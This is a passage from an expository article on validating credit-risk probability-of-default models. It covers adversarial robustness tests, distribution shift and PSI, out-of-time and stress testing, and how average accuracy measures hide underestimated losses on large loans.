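The random flips did moderate damage, raising the number of pairs of a defaulter and a repayer that the models ranked wrongly from about 10 in every 100 to about 14. The AUC understates the harm from deliberate changes. After DeepFool, the transformer missed half the defaulters, although its AUC was 0.856, which many lenders would accept. The neural network seems to have resisted DeepFool, but a simpler attack that shifted the inputs by a fixed amount cut the share of defaulters the network identified to 69.8%. A reviewer who had run only DeepFool would have missed this weakness.

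Niewzwaag and colleagues also retrained the models with altered applications making up a fifth of the training data. The transformer's AUC against the fixed-size attack rose to 0.980, higher than its score on honest applications. The researchers explain that the model had learned to recognize the alteration itself, which made the altered defaulters easier to pick out. The score therefore overstates how well the model judges credit. The same model scored 0.858 against random flips, slightly worse than before the retraining. A bank should be skeptical of good results on a test that the developer trained the model for. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more balanced results.

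None of these credit experiments compared PDs far beyond the observed data with actual defaults on unusually large loans, which leaves a gap for a business lender. The three models didn't include a boosted-tree model, and the study measured ranking and classification, not whether the PDs were still accurate. The random flips also stayed within the range of the observed data. The case against trusting a PD far beyond that range therefore rests on the mathematics of the models and on work in other fields.

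### Are extreme cases too rare to matter?

A developer might reasonably object that the test uses made-up borrowers, that only one loan in 400 in the invented portfolio was above $500,000, and that any model will do something odd if a reviewer tries enough strange inputs. Prakash R and colleagues avoid large input changes for a related reason. A good model should respond to such changes, so a big movement in the PD is not a sign of a fault.

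The objection is right about impossible borrowers, and reporting a strange PD for a firm with negative revenue is not useful. The objection is weaker for applications that are possible but absent from the records. Counting loans also understates the importance of these applications, since one $5 million loan puts as much money at risk as 100 loans of $50,000.

Cases that were rare in the past may not stay rare, because borrowers respond to prices. Suppose the true PD on $5 million loans is 6.1% and the bank expects to lose 60% of the balance in a default. It needs to charge about 3.7% a year to cover expected losses. If its flat model estimates a PD of 2%, it will charge only 1.2%. Competitors who estimate the risk correctly will quote rates about 2.5 percentage points higher, so large borrowers will come to this bank, and the model's error is most damaging on their loans.

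How much testing is worthwhile depends on which input values the bank can receive. A card issuer has little to learn from testing a $300,000 limit if its system can't grant more than $30,000 and its data include thousands of customers at $30,000. It should still test very high incomes and missing fields, which its system does accept. A business lender with no firm ceiling on loan size has much more to learn from testing very large loans. The calculations need little computing power, but judging whether a strange PD is a fault takes skilled reviewers' time, so it makes sense to start with the inputs that determine how much money the bank could lose.

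## Testing a model against economic conditions it has not seen

A credit model can be inaccurate for an ordinary borrower if the economy changes. Suppose a firm borrowed $2 million in 2021 at a floating rate of 4%, so that it owed $80,000 a year in interest and had $200,000 a year available to pay it. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by 5.25 percentage points. If the loan's rate rose by the same amount, the firm's interest rose to $185,000 a year. Its loan amount, revenue and payment record could have stayed well within the range of the bank's data. A model that uses only those inputs would return the same probability of default (PD) as in 2021, although the firm now had almost no margin for a bad year.

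The reviewer has to test whether the relation between inputs and default holds when economic conditions change. Testing the model at extreme input values would not reveal a change in that relation.

### Different borrowers, or the same borrowers behaving differently

A bank's default rate can rise because the bank has more risky borrowers, or because borrowers with the same characteristics default more often. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of borrowers, and concept drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and default.

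For example, a bank might lend to salaried and self-employed people, using a model that correctly assigns them PDs of 2% and 8%, respectively. The table shows two ways the overall default rate could rise to 5%.

| | Self-employed share | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Overall default rate | Model's average PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 20% | 2% | 8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
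| Mix changes | 50% | 2% | 8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Relation changes | 20% | 2% | 17% | 5.0% | 3.2% |

A credit model remains accurate when only the mix of borrowers changes, so a shift toward riskier borrowers requires a larger reserve but not a new model. The model becomes inaccurate if the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default changes. For example, it may predict 320 defaults on 10,000 loans when 500 occur.

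Banks commonly measure changes in mix with the population stability index (PSI). They sort borrowers into bands by score or by a single input, and compare each band's current share, *aᵢ*, with its share in the development data, *eᵢ*:

PSI = the sum, over all bands, of (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

For the change in mix above, the PSI is

(0.50 − 0.80) × ln(0.50 / 0.80) + (0.50 − 0.20) × ln(0.50 / 0.20) = 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.416

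The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the shares of borrowers in each score or input band differ between the development sample and the current population. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. If only the relation between the inputs and default changes, the shares stay the same and the PSI is exactly zero. A low PSI is therefore no evidence that the model's probabilities of default are still accurate.

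Reviewers should also check which formula their software uses for the PSI. Sudjianto and Zhang treat the PSI as another name for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the two are different measures. For the same change in mix, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.05, so a bank that applied the 0.25 threshold to it would miss the shift.

### Separating the two causes

A reviewer can separate the causes by reweighting the development data to match today's mix of borrowers and measuring the model's performance on the reweighted data. In the example, each self-employed borrower in the development data gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 and each salaried borrower gets 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. The reweighted default rate is 5.0%, which matches the new rate, so the change in mix explains the whole rise.

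With dozens of inputs, the reviewer can't calculate the weights by hand. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, describes a method that trains a second model to guess whether a borrower comes from the old period or the current one. If that model gives an old borrower a probability *p* of being current, the borrower's weight is

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (number of old borrowers / number of current borrowers)

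Wang, a model validator at Citigroup, tested the method on simulated data and measured performance with the KS statistic, the largest gap at any cutoff between the shares of defaulters and repayers who score below it. In one simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and the KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old borrowers to match the new mix gave 20.7%, so the change in mix accounted for roughly all of the fall. In another, the mix stayed the same but the scores separated defaulters from repayers less well, and the KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting gave 75.4%, which correctly ruled out the mix as the cause.

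In the simulation where the mix stayed the same, the second model should have done no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5, but it scored 0.644. It had probably fitted random differences between the samples, so a reviewer should check it on borrowers it was not trained on. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest an alternative that needs no second model. For each new borrower, the reviewer finds the most similar borrower in the development data, then compares the credit model's errors on the new borrowers with its errors on their matches.

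Both methods adjust only for recorded inputs. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied mortgage lenders that increasingly sold their loans to investors. The lenders' behavior changed the link between the recorded inputs and default, so a model fitted when they sold few loans later predicted too few defaults. This happened among borrowers for whom "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression, mattered most. An analyst using reweighting would attribute the error to a change in that link, though part of the cause may be that lenders were accepting different people with the same recorded inputs.

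### Training on good years and testing on bad ones

The most direct check is an out-of-time test, in which the developer fits the model to loans from one period and uses it to predict defaults in another. The 2026 guidance still mentions such tests, but choosing test years with poor economic conditions is now a matter of professional practice.

If a model predicts default within 24 months, then in January 2008 the bank knew the full outcome only for loans made by the end of 2005. A developer who trains on loans from 2006 and 2007 is using defaults from 2008 and 2009, the crisis that the test is supposed to keep hidden. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) avoids this problem by training on one quarter and testing on data from eight quarters later, to match the period over which it measures default. Its neural networks did substantially better than logistic regression.

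A bank can also test a model on loans that predate its training data. For example, it can apply a current model trained on the calm years from 2012 to 2019 to loans from 2007, if it still has the records. The result shows whether a model trained only on good years can identify the borrowers who default in bad ones, though it is not a forecast.

A bank with no recession in its data can at least test the model on a sample that gives more weight to vulnerable borrowers. Suppose these are the 10% of borrowers whose debts exceed half their income. The model predicts that 6% of them will default, but 9% do, while for everyone else it correctly predicts 2%. Over the whole sample, the predicted default rate is 2.4% and the outcome is 2.7%, which looks acceptable. If the reviewer reweights the sample so that vulnerable borrowers make up 40% of it, the prediction is 3.6% and the outcome is 4.8%.

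Reweighting makes the result less precise because a few borrowers get large weights. Here, 10,000 reweighted loans give an estimate about as precise as 5,000 unweighted ones would. Reweighting also simulates only a change in the mix of borrowers. The vulnerable borrowers in the sample were observed in a good year for jobs and house prices, so their default rate in a recession could be well above 9%.

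### What happened to the models in 2008

The 2008 crisis remains the best-documented case of credit models failing together. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) recounts an earlier study in which researchers fitted a model to subprime mortgages from 2003 and applied it to similar loans from 2006. The model underpredicted defaults by roughly 40%.

Kiefer and Mayock compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods on millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Both kinds of model quickly became inaccurate on loans from other years. This also happened with loans made after 2008, so the housing boom can't be the whole explanation. Using a long-running household survey, they found that the variables lenders record when they make a loan did not have a stable relation to the later events that trigger default.

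In the same study, training on loans from a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the random forest. A developer therefore can't assume that adding recession data will make a flexible model stable.

For credit cards, prediction errors depended on the type of borrower. *Credit Risk Modeling in Segmented Portfolios* (Canals-Cerdá and Kerr, 2015) models US card defaults from 2001 to 2011 with unemployment among the inputs. One version of the model assumed that unemployment affected all borrowers in the same way. For prime borrowers, who have good credit scores, it predicted a default rate of 1.00% at the height of the financial crisis, but the actual rate was 1.82%. For subprime borrowers, it predicted 18% too many defaults. Letting the effect of unemployment vary with the credit score reduced the errors to about 10% for prime borrowers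 and 6% for subprime borrowers.

Subprime borrowers default often even in good times, so their default rate rose proportionally less in the recession than that of prime borrowers. Between 2004–2006 and 2009, the subprime rate rose by about a third, from 13.1% to 17.3%, while the prime rate more than doubled, from 0.6% to 1.6%. *Bankcard performance during the Great Recession* reports that logistic regressions fitted to consumer records from 2000 to early 2008 predicted too many subprime defaults and far too few prime ones, especially among people to whom lenders had given large credit limits during the boom.

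Canals-Cerdá and Kerr also varied the training period. When they fitted the better version only to data up to 2008, it predicted 16% too many defaults for 2008–2011. With data up to 2011 the excess was 4%, but those data included the years being predicted. The 16% overprediction shows that a model fitted to too little recession data is not always too optimistic.

### The pandemic, and the years since

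Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, ran out-of-time tests on about 539,000 US mortgages. For each year from 2008 to 2022, they fitted their models to data from all earlier years and predicted that year's defaults. Their simplest model was in effect a logistic regression. Others added a map of regional risk that the recorded inputs did not explain, and some replaced the linear formula with boosted trees.

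The fairest comparison is between the linear and boosted models that included the fixed regional map. Their average AUCs were almost the same, at 0.770 and 0.772. The boosted model was better calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed default rates of 0.9 percentage points, against 1.1 for the linear model. Even a gap of 0.9 points is large when only about 1.6% of mortgages defaulted in an average year.

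In 2008 all the models still ranked borrowers well, but they misjudged how many would default. The linear models clearly overestimated losses for 2009 and underestimated them for 2010, while the boosted models came closer. In 2020 the rank-ordering itself got much worse for every model. Kündig and Sigrist attribute this to lockdowns, which caused defaults in a different way from an ordinary downturn. Congress also let many mortgage borrowers suspend payments, and some of these loans may have been recorded as defaults because the study counted any loan 90 days behind as a default. After the 2020 spike in defaults entered the training data, all the models predicted very high worst-case losses for 2021 that did not occur.

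Models can also lose accuracy without a recession. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) fitted boosted trees to Lending Club loans made before 2010 and tested them on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018, a period of steady growth. The average AUC was 0.608, compared with 0.661 for a model refitted every year. The true benefit of refitting is probably smaller, because each refit used loans from the three preceding years. Lending Club loans run for three or five years, so a lender would not yet have known the outcomes of many of them.

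The choice of algorithm appears to make little difference to rank-ordering in later periods. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), logistic regression had an AUC of 0.882 on borrowers from a later period, and the boosted-tree program XGBoost had 0.885. A new model that treats each borrower's credit history as a curve over time reached 0.890, but its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) compares several algorithms to diagnose what kind of shift has occurred. If logistic regression, boosted trees and a random forest all get worse on the same later loans, the cause is probably the loans rather than a quirk of one algorithm.

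There is much less evidence on the interest-rate rises that began in 2022. The tests by Kündig and Sigrist include that year, but their data contain only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, whose rates did not rise. A bank with floating-rate business loans, like the one at the start of this section, has to rely on its own records. It could fit the model to outcomes up to 2021, then check its predictions against actual defaults from 2022 to 2025.

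### From a PD model to a scenario stress test

A scenario stress test replaces the actual recession used in an out-of-time test with a hypothetical one designed by the bank or its supervisor, in which unemployment might, for example, rise from 4.5% to 10%. The bank recalculates each loan's PD and expected loss under those conditions, usually quarter by quarter over two or three years.

A probability of default (PD) model can be tested against an economic scenario only if something in the model responds to that scenario. *Forecasting and Stress Testing Credit Card Default Using Dynamic Models* (Bellotti, 2017) describes traditional default models as static. They use the borrower's characteristics and credit history but no economic variables. If such a model gives an average PD of 2% on a $1 billion portfolio, it will give 2% whether unemployment is 4.5% or 10%. If the loss given default (LGD)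 rises from 40% to 50% in a recession because collateral sells for less, the bank's estimated loss increases only from $8 million to $10 million.

Now suppose the model includes unemployment, and each extra percentage point adds 0.2 to the log-odds of default. Unemployment rises by 5.5 points in the scenario, so the log-odds rise from −3.89 (a PD of 2%) to −3.89 + 0.2 × 5.5 = −2.79 (a PD of 5.8%), and the estimated loss is about $29 million.

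A bank can sometimes make a static model respond to a recession by changing its inputs. For instance, a fall in house prices raises each mortgage's loan-to-value ratio. But the bank needs further models to project how the recession would change incomes, card balances and late payments, and it still assumes that the relationship between these inputs and default stays the same.

Adding unemployment to a model helps only if unemployment varies enough in the data to measure its effect. Canals-Cerdá and Kerr point out that studies of card defaults from the 1990s and early 2000s often found no consistent effect, partly because unemployment had changed little. Between 2000 and 2007, the unemployment rate never rose above 6.3%. A boosted-tree model fitted to those years would have given the same PDs at 10% unemployment as at 6.3%.

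The effect can also differ between recessions. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, yet losses on credit cards fell over the following year as the government sent money to households and lenders let people postpone payments. A model that had learned the effect of unemployment from 2008 would have predicted a large rise in card defaults that did not happen. *How magic a bullet is machine learning for credit analysis?* notes that other machine-learning studies of default have left out economic conditions after the loan was made, so there is little published evidence on how well flexible models capture these effects.

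### Which banks have to run the tests

Formal stress-testing requirements cover only large institutions. The annual supervisory stress test applies to bank holding companies and US holding companies of foreign banks with $100 billion or more in assets, according to a Federal Reserve notice from February 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) included 32 banks in the 2026 test. It runs the test with its own models, so a bank's PD model does not determine the result.

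Some of these companies, and some state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, must also run their own stress tests. A 2018 law set the general threshold for company-run tests at more than $250 billion in assets. A weak PD model directly affects the results of those tests because the bank produces the estimates itself.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to disclose more about its stress-test models and to change some of them. It kept most of the 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). When it settled the scenarios in February 2026, it also left the capital requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

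A $12 billion bank therefore has no such obligation, but US accounting rules still require its loan reserves to reflect reasonable forecasts of future economic conditions.

### A handful of recessions

Developers often object that there have been too few recessions to validate a model against. The United States has had three since 2000, and they had little in common. Kündig and Sigrist concede that forecasts of portfolio losses are inherently difficult to judge with so few independent years of data.

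A large number of loans does not solve this. If each borrower has a PD of *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults in the same year, the standard deviation of the yearly default rate on *n* loans is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*n*)] )

With a million loans, a PD of 2% and no correlation between defaults, the standard deviation of the default rate is 0.014 percentage points, so even a tiny miss would count against the model. With a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, and an actual default rate of 3% would be quite consistent with a correct PD of 2%.

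A model that predicted the losses of 2008 well has passed only one test, and may have done so by luck. If the developer tried ten versions and kept the one that did best on 2008, the result does not show how the model handles unseen conditions, because the 2008 data was used to choose the model.

A bad result is more informative. When a model underpredicts prime defaults by 45%, the bank knows at least one way the model can fail and can look for the reason. A bank can also get some evidence from regional differences in the last crisis, when unemployment reached about 14% in Nevada and Michigan and 12% in California, against a national peak of about 10%. It could fit a model to the states with milder downturns and test it on the harder-hit ones, though all of them shared the same interest rates and federal policies.

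A small number of recessions can't support a precise loss estimate. In the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC later adopted, the Federal Reserve and the OCC suggested giving a range of outputs to avoid false precision, and this is still sensible. In the example above, if past recessions are consistent with an unemployment effect between 0.15 and 0.30, the estimated loss on the $1 billion portfolio ranges from about $22 million to $48 million. A bank whose board sees only the $29 million figure may hold too little capital.

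## How good average accuracy can hide losses on large loans

A model can also underestimate losses in an ordinary year if its errors are mainly on the largest loans. The usual performance measures don't reveal this well because they count every loan equally, whatever its balance.

A hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 business loans shows how large the effect can be. The bank loses 40% of the balance whenever a borrower defaults.

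| | Small loans | Large loans | Whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Balance of each loan | $20,000 | $5 million | $69,800 on average |
| Total balance | $198 million | $500 million | $698 million |
| Predicted PD | 3% | 2% | 2.99% |
| True PD | 3% | 6% | 3.03% |
| Predicted expected loss | $2.4 million | $4.0 million | $6.4 million |
| True expected loss | $2.4 million | $12.0 million | $14.4 million |

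The model predicts 299 defaults where the bank should expect 303, an error of about 1%. But if the bank used the model to set its reserve, it would set aside less than half of what it should expect to lose.

### Measures that count every loan once

Accuracy is the share of loans that a model classifies correctly when it predicts default for every loan with a PD above the bank's chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, the model predicts that all 10,000 borrowers will repay. In a year with 303 defaults, it classifies 9,697 loans correctly, or 97%. A model with the correct PD of 6% for the large loans would have the same accuracy.

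Average calibration compares the mean PD, here 2.99%, with the share of loans that default, here 3.03%. The Brier score averages the squared gap between PD and outcome over all loans. For a group with true PD *r* and predicted PD *p*, the expected score is *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)². The first term is unavoidable because even a correct PD doesn't identify which borrowers will default, and the second is the penalty for a wrong PD. The model's expected Brier score is 0.02939, against 0.02937 for a model with the correct PDs, a difference too small for any reviewer to notice.

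The AUC compares pairs, each made up of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid. Of the 303 expected defaulters, 297 have small loans, as do 9,603 of the 9,697 borrowers who repay, so about 97% of the pairs contain no large loan. Suppose the PDs vary among the small borrowers and the model ranks them with an AUC of 0.80. The AUC for the whole portfolio can then range only from 0.777, if the model ranks every pair with a large loan wrongly, to 0.806, if it ranks all of those pairs correctly.

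Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows that the AUC and the Brier score are both built from averages, over different cutoffs, of the share of defaulters above the cutoff minus the share of repayers above it. The AUC gives equal weight to rejecting the riskiest 10% of applicants, the riskiest 20%, and so on. The Brier score gives equal weight to every PD cutoff, so a cutoff of 90% counts as much as one of 5%, even if the lender would never use the 90% cutoff. Baranovski proposes a measure that puts the weight on the cutoffs the lender uses. That would help a lender whose decisions are all close to its approval line, but the measure is still based on shares of borrowers, so a default on $5 million counts the same as one on $20,000.

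Current research on loan default relies heavily on measures of this kind. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026), which uses Lending Club data, assesses models by measures including precision (the share of flagged loans that default), recall (the share of defaults that the model flags) and the Brier score. A missed default on a $1,000 loan lowers recall as much as one on a $40,000 loan. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) had already pointed out that customers have different credit lines, and it set the cost of a missed default at the credit line times the loss given default (LGD). In the invented portfolio, that cost is $8,000 for a small loan and $2 million for a large one.

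The Brier score is a simple average, so a reviewer can calculate it separately for each group. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) recommends this because the AUC is harder to split. The small loans score 0.0291 and the large loans 0.0580. The large loans score worse mainly because outcomes are harder to predict where defaults are more common. Even a correct PD of 6% would have given them a score of 0.0564. The reviewer would do better to compare predicted and actual default rates in each group.

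### The covariance between balance and error

The $8 million shortfall follows from a short piece of algebra. Let *Eᵢ* be the exposure on loan *i*, meaning the balance at default, and let *eᵢ* be the error in its PD, true minus predicted. The sum of *Eᵢeᵢ* over all *N* loans is the defaulted balance that the model fails to predict, and multiplying it by the LGD gives the missing expected loss. Writing each exposure as the average plus a deviation from the average gives

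sum of *Eᵢeᵢ* = mean(*E*) × sum of *eᵢ* + sum of (*Eᵢ* − mean(*E*)) × *eᵢ*

The first term is *N* × mean(*E*) × mean(*e*). The second is *N* times the covariance of exposure and error, which is the average of (*Eᵢ* − mean(*E*)) × (*eᵢ* − mean(*e*)). Leaving out mean(*e*) makes no difference, because the deviations from mean(*E*) add up to zero. Therefore

sum of *Eᵢeᵢ* = *N* × [mean(*E*) × mean(*e*) + cov(*E*, *e*)]

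If a model is perfectly calibrated on average, mean(*e*) is zero and the first term disappears, but the covariance can still be any size.

In the invented portfolio, the mean exposure is $69,800 and the mean error is 0.04 percentage points, so the first term is 10,000 × $69,800 × 0.0004 = $279,200. The whole sum is $500 million × 0.04 = $20 million, which leaves about $19.7 million for the covariance term. At an LGD of 40%, the error in the average accounts for $0.1 million of the shortfall and the covariance accounts for $7.9 million.

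A developer who noticed the small error in the average might recalibrate the model by adding 0.04 percentage points to every PD. The average would then be exactly right, at 3.03%, but the predicted loss would rise only from $6.4 million to $6.5 million, which is still $7.9 million too low.

The covariance equals the standard deviation of the exposures times the standard deviation of the errors times the correlation between them. It is zero if all loans are the same size, if the PD is wrong by the same amount for everyone, or if the errors are unrelated to size. For a lender whose loans are fairly similar in size, the covariance therefore adds little to losses. Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans averaging $20,000, with a standard deviation of $6,000, and its PD errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Even if the errors were perfectly correlated with the balances, the covariance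 would add only $240,000 to an expected loss of about $2.4 million.

The calculation assumes the same LGD for every loan. If LGD varies, the bank should replace *E* with exposure times LGD. With an LGD of 20% on the large loans, perhaps because they have better collateral, the shortfall would be $4 million instead of $8 million. The bank should check whether its own large loans do have better collateral, because *Bank Liquidity Provision across the Firm Size Distribution* (Chodorow-Reich, Darmouni and colleagues, 2020) found that small firms posted more collateral than large ones. Its data covered two-thirds of corporate lending by US banks.

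### Do large loans default more often?

The best US evidence comes from commercial property loans. *Determinants of Pandemic-era CRE Distress* (Glancy and Kurtzman, 2025) uses the confidential data that large banks file for the Federal Reserve's stress tests to follow 42,267 loans that were outstanding at the end of 2022. It counts a loan as delinquent if it was at least 30 days late or the bank had stopped accruing interest on it. In 2023, 0.99% of the loans were delinquent, but the figure was 3.23% when each loan was weighted by its original balance.

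By the same algebra, the balance-weighted rate exceeds the plain rate by the covariance between balance and delinquency, divided by the mean balance. A model that gave every one of these loans the correct average rate of 0.99% would have understated the delinquent balance by more than two-thirds.

Almost all of this effect came from offices. In a regression on loans still outstanding at the end of 2023, doubling the balance went with an increase in delinquency of about 1.6 percentage points for office loans, but only 0.1 points for other property loans. A simple decision tree gave the following rates:

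| Loans | Delinquency rate |
|---|---|
| Property other than offices, any balance | 0.5% |
| Offices, up to $23.3 million | 1.4% |
| Offices, above $23.3 million, in cities with less remote work | 8.4% |
| Offices, above $23.3 million, in cities with more remote work | 22.9% |

Those figures describe a period when remote work had emptied many large office buildings and interest rates had risen sharply. Delinquency also does not always lead to default, since many borrowers who are 30 days late catch up. Banks had often extended the due dates of large loans. Among loans due in 2023, a loan on a property worth twice as much was about seven percentage points more likely to be extended. If extensions hid defaults, the true effect of size would be even larger, but Glancy and Kurtzman think this is unlikely because banks granted the extra extensions mostly to loans under less stress.

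GlobeSt's *Office Loans Push CRE Delinquencies Higher at Biggest Banks* (2026) reports an analysis of 4,341 banks at the end of 2025, in which commercial property delinquency still rose with bank size, though a bank's size is only a rough guide to the size of its loans. The gap may be narrowing. According to CRE Daily's *Largest US Banks Cut CRE Delinquencies as Others Creep Up*, the rate fell from about 1.9% to 1.5% at banks with more than $100 billion in assets and rose modestly in most groups of smaller banks.

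Some researchers doubt that small banks' loans are as healthy as they look. *Regional Banks and CRE Risks* (2025) describes it as surprising that delinquency tripled at large banks after 2019 but stayed below 1% at regional ones. Glancy and Kurtzman investigated the gap by applying their large-bank models to small banks' loans. Loan size, location and property type accounted for 70% to 80% of the difference in delinquency, and small banks' low holdings of large office loans explained about half of the difference. Hidden losses could therefore explain only a limited part of it.

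In small-business lending, by contrast, small loans may well default more often than large ones. Funder Intel, a trade site for loan brokers, reports that loans of less than $350,000 backed by the Small Business Administration (SBA) default much more often than those above $2 million because small borrowers have less to fall back on, but it gives no default rates for either group. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that small firms pay higher interest margins than large ones after controlling for other characteristics. The higher margins are consistent with higher risk, but they may also reflect the lender's need to recover its fixed costs on a small loan.

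Such patterns can change quickly. Cobalt Intelligence's *SBA Chief Loeffler Pushes Congress to Double the $5 Million Loan Cap*, a vendor's newsletter, reports that the early default rate on SBA loans of $500,000 to $1 million rose from 0.56% in 2025 to 1.41% in 2026. Both trade sources are much weaker evidence than the study of commercial property, but together they are reason enough not to assume that large loans are always riskier.

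The shortfall depends on the model's errors, not on how risky the loans are. If large loans default more often and the model's PDs are correspondingly higher, the covariance is zero. By the end of 2023, the large banks' own PDs for office loans were about 2.3 percentage points higher for each doubling of loan size. If large loans are safer than a model predicts, the covariance is negative. If the true PD on the $5 million loans were 1%, the expected loss would be $4.4 million, and the bank would reserve too much and probably lose good borrowers to cheaper lenders.

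### Why a model underestimates the risk of large loans

The simplest cause is a shortage of large loans in the development data. A year of data from the invented portfolio would contain about 297 defaults on small loans and six on large ones. By chance, there might be only two defaults on large loans in a given year, which would lead a developer to the PD of 2%. If the data stop well below $5 million, a boosted-tree model gives any bigger loan the same PD as the largest loans in the data.

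Equal weighting during fitting makes the problem worse. Developers commonly fit PD models by minimizing log loss, which is

−(1/*N*) × the sum, over all loans, of [*yᵢ* ln(PD*ᵢ*) + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − PD*ᵢ*)]

where *yᵢ* is 1 if borrower *i* defaults and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no balances. In the invented portfolio, predicting 2% instead of 6% for the 100 large loans raises the total log loss by about 2.7. Being wrong by 0.4 percentage points on the 9,900 small loans raises it by about the same amount. In expected losses, however, the first error is worth $8 million and the second about $0.3 million. A fitting program that has to trade one error against the other will treat them as equally important.

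Some developers give extra weight to defaulters, as in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, but a default on $5 million still gets the same weight as one on $20,000. Developers also tend to choose a model's settings by its average error per loan, as Glancy and Kurtzman did for their more flexible models. Weighting loans by balance during fitting could help, but it has drawbacks.

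Outlier treatment can remove the evidence of losses on large loans altogether. The interquartile-range rule would flag all 100 large loans in the invented portfolio. If a developer then capped the loan amount, the model's data would no longer show how large these loans are. A developer might instead remove them as unrepresentative because they are only 1% of the loans, even though they account for 72% of the money. If the developer removes them from the test data too, the predicted PD and the default rate will both be 3%, and the test will show no error.

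Developers also merge groups that have too few loans. Suppose a bank has 900 loans of $150,000 with a true PD of 1.5%, and 100 loans of $5 million with a true PD of 6%. It requires at least 1,000 loans in a group, so it combines them all as "loans over $100,000". The combined PD of 1.95% correctly predicts the number of defaults in the group. But if the bank loses 40% of the balance on each default, the predicted loss is $5.0 million and the true expected loss is $12.8 million. A boosted-tree program does much the same when the developer sets a minimum number of loans for each final group.

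Something similar happened to the decision tree in the study of commercial property. Each of its predictions was the actual delinquency rate of a group of loans, so it had to be right on average. But when Glancy and Kurtzman weighted the predictions by balance, the tree predicted a delinquency rate of 2.19% for large banks, below the actual rate of 2.61%. They suggest that the tree's single size cutoff of $23.3 million was too crude, because delinquency kept rising with size above it. A linear regression and a random forest came within 0.02 percentage points of the actual rate. A machine-learning model can therefore predict delinquency on large loans accurately if it has enough of them to learn from, as these models did.

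The last cause is a risk that grows with loan size but is missing from the model's inputs. Among office loans, whether held by banks or packaged into securities, Glancy and Kurtzman found that doubling the property's value was associated with a delinquency rate 1.4 percentage points higher. The difference fell to 1.0 points when they controlled for the building's location, and to 0.7 when they also controlled for its occupancy and income. These three factors therefore explained about half of the apparent effect of size, and a model could have included them as inputs.

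Refinancing is another such risk. Many commercial property loans leave most of the debt due in one sum at the end, which the borrower usually needs a new loan to repay. Loans that came due in 2023 were about 12 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than others; for office loans, the difference was nearly 20 points. The Federal Reserve's *Model Changes for the 2025 Stress Test* describes an adjustment to the agency's PD model for loans that approach their due date with little income to cover the payments. CoStar's *Large Banks Face Higher Risk From Commercial Property Loans, Sparking Increased Concern* cites a Federal Reserve finding that office loans above $100 million had the lowest refinancing success of any commercial property loans in 2023. A model that didn't use the due date would probably have been least accurate on those loans.

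### Concentration and the spread of losses

Even with the correct PDs, a few large loans make a bank's losses harder to predict. In the invented portfolio, one default on a large loan costs $2 million, as much as 250 defaults on small ones. A common measure of this is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If *wᵢ* is loan *i*'s share of the total balance,

*H* = the sum, over all loans, of *wᵢ*²

For 10,000 loans of equal size, *H* is 0.0001. For the invented portfolio it is 0.0051, which makes the portfolio as concentrated as one with about 195 equal loans (1 divided by *H*). If the bank replaced ten of its $5 million loans with one $50 million loan at the same PD, that number would fall to 102, although the expected loss would not change.

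If every loan has the same PD, *p*, and any two defaults have correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the share of the balance that defaults is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [*H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*)] )

This is the formula for the yearly default rate with *H* in place of 1/*n*. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) explains that the number of loans matters because each loan's default is perfectly correlated with itself, which has a larger effect when there are fewer loans to average over.

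If defaults are independent, the yearly loss on the invented portfolio has an expected value of $14.4 million and a standard deviation of about $4.8 million. If the bank had spread the same $698 million over 10,000 equal loans with the same expected loss, the standard deviation would be $0.6 million. Correlation between defaults narrows this gap because a recession would hurt both portfolios, though the large loans would still add to the damage. With a balance-weighted PD of 5.1% and a default correlation of 0.01, the defaulting share of the balance has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points in the concentrated portfolio and 2.2 in the evenly spread one.

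Standard capital formulas do not cover this extra risk. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) explains that the formula in the international Basel II rules assumes no single loan is more than a tiny share of the portfolio. Real portfolios can be much more concentrated. GlobeSt's *Here's Where the Big Bank CRE Pains Are Greatest* (2024) reports that a single large loan contributed heavily to a jump in the distress rate for a segment of commercial property lending.

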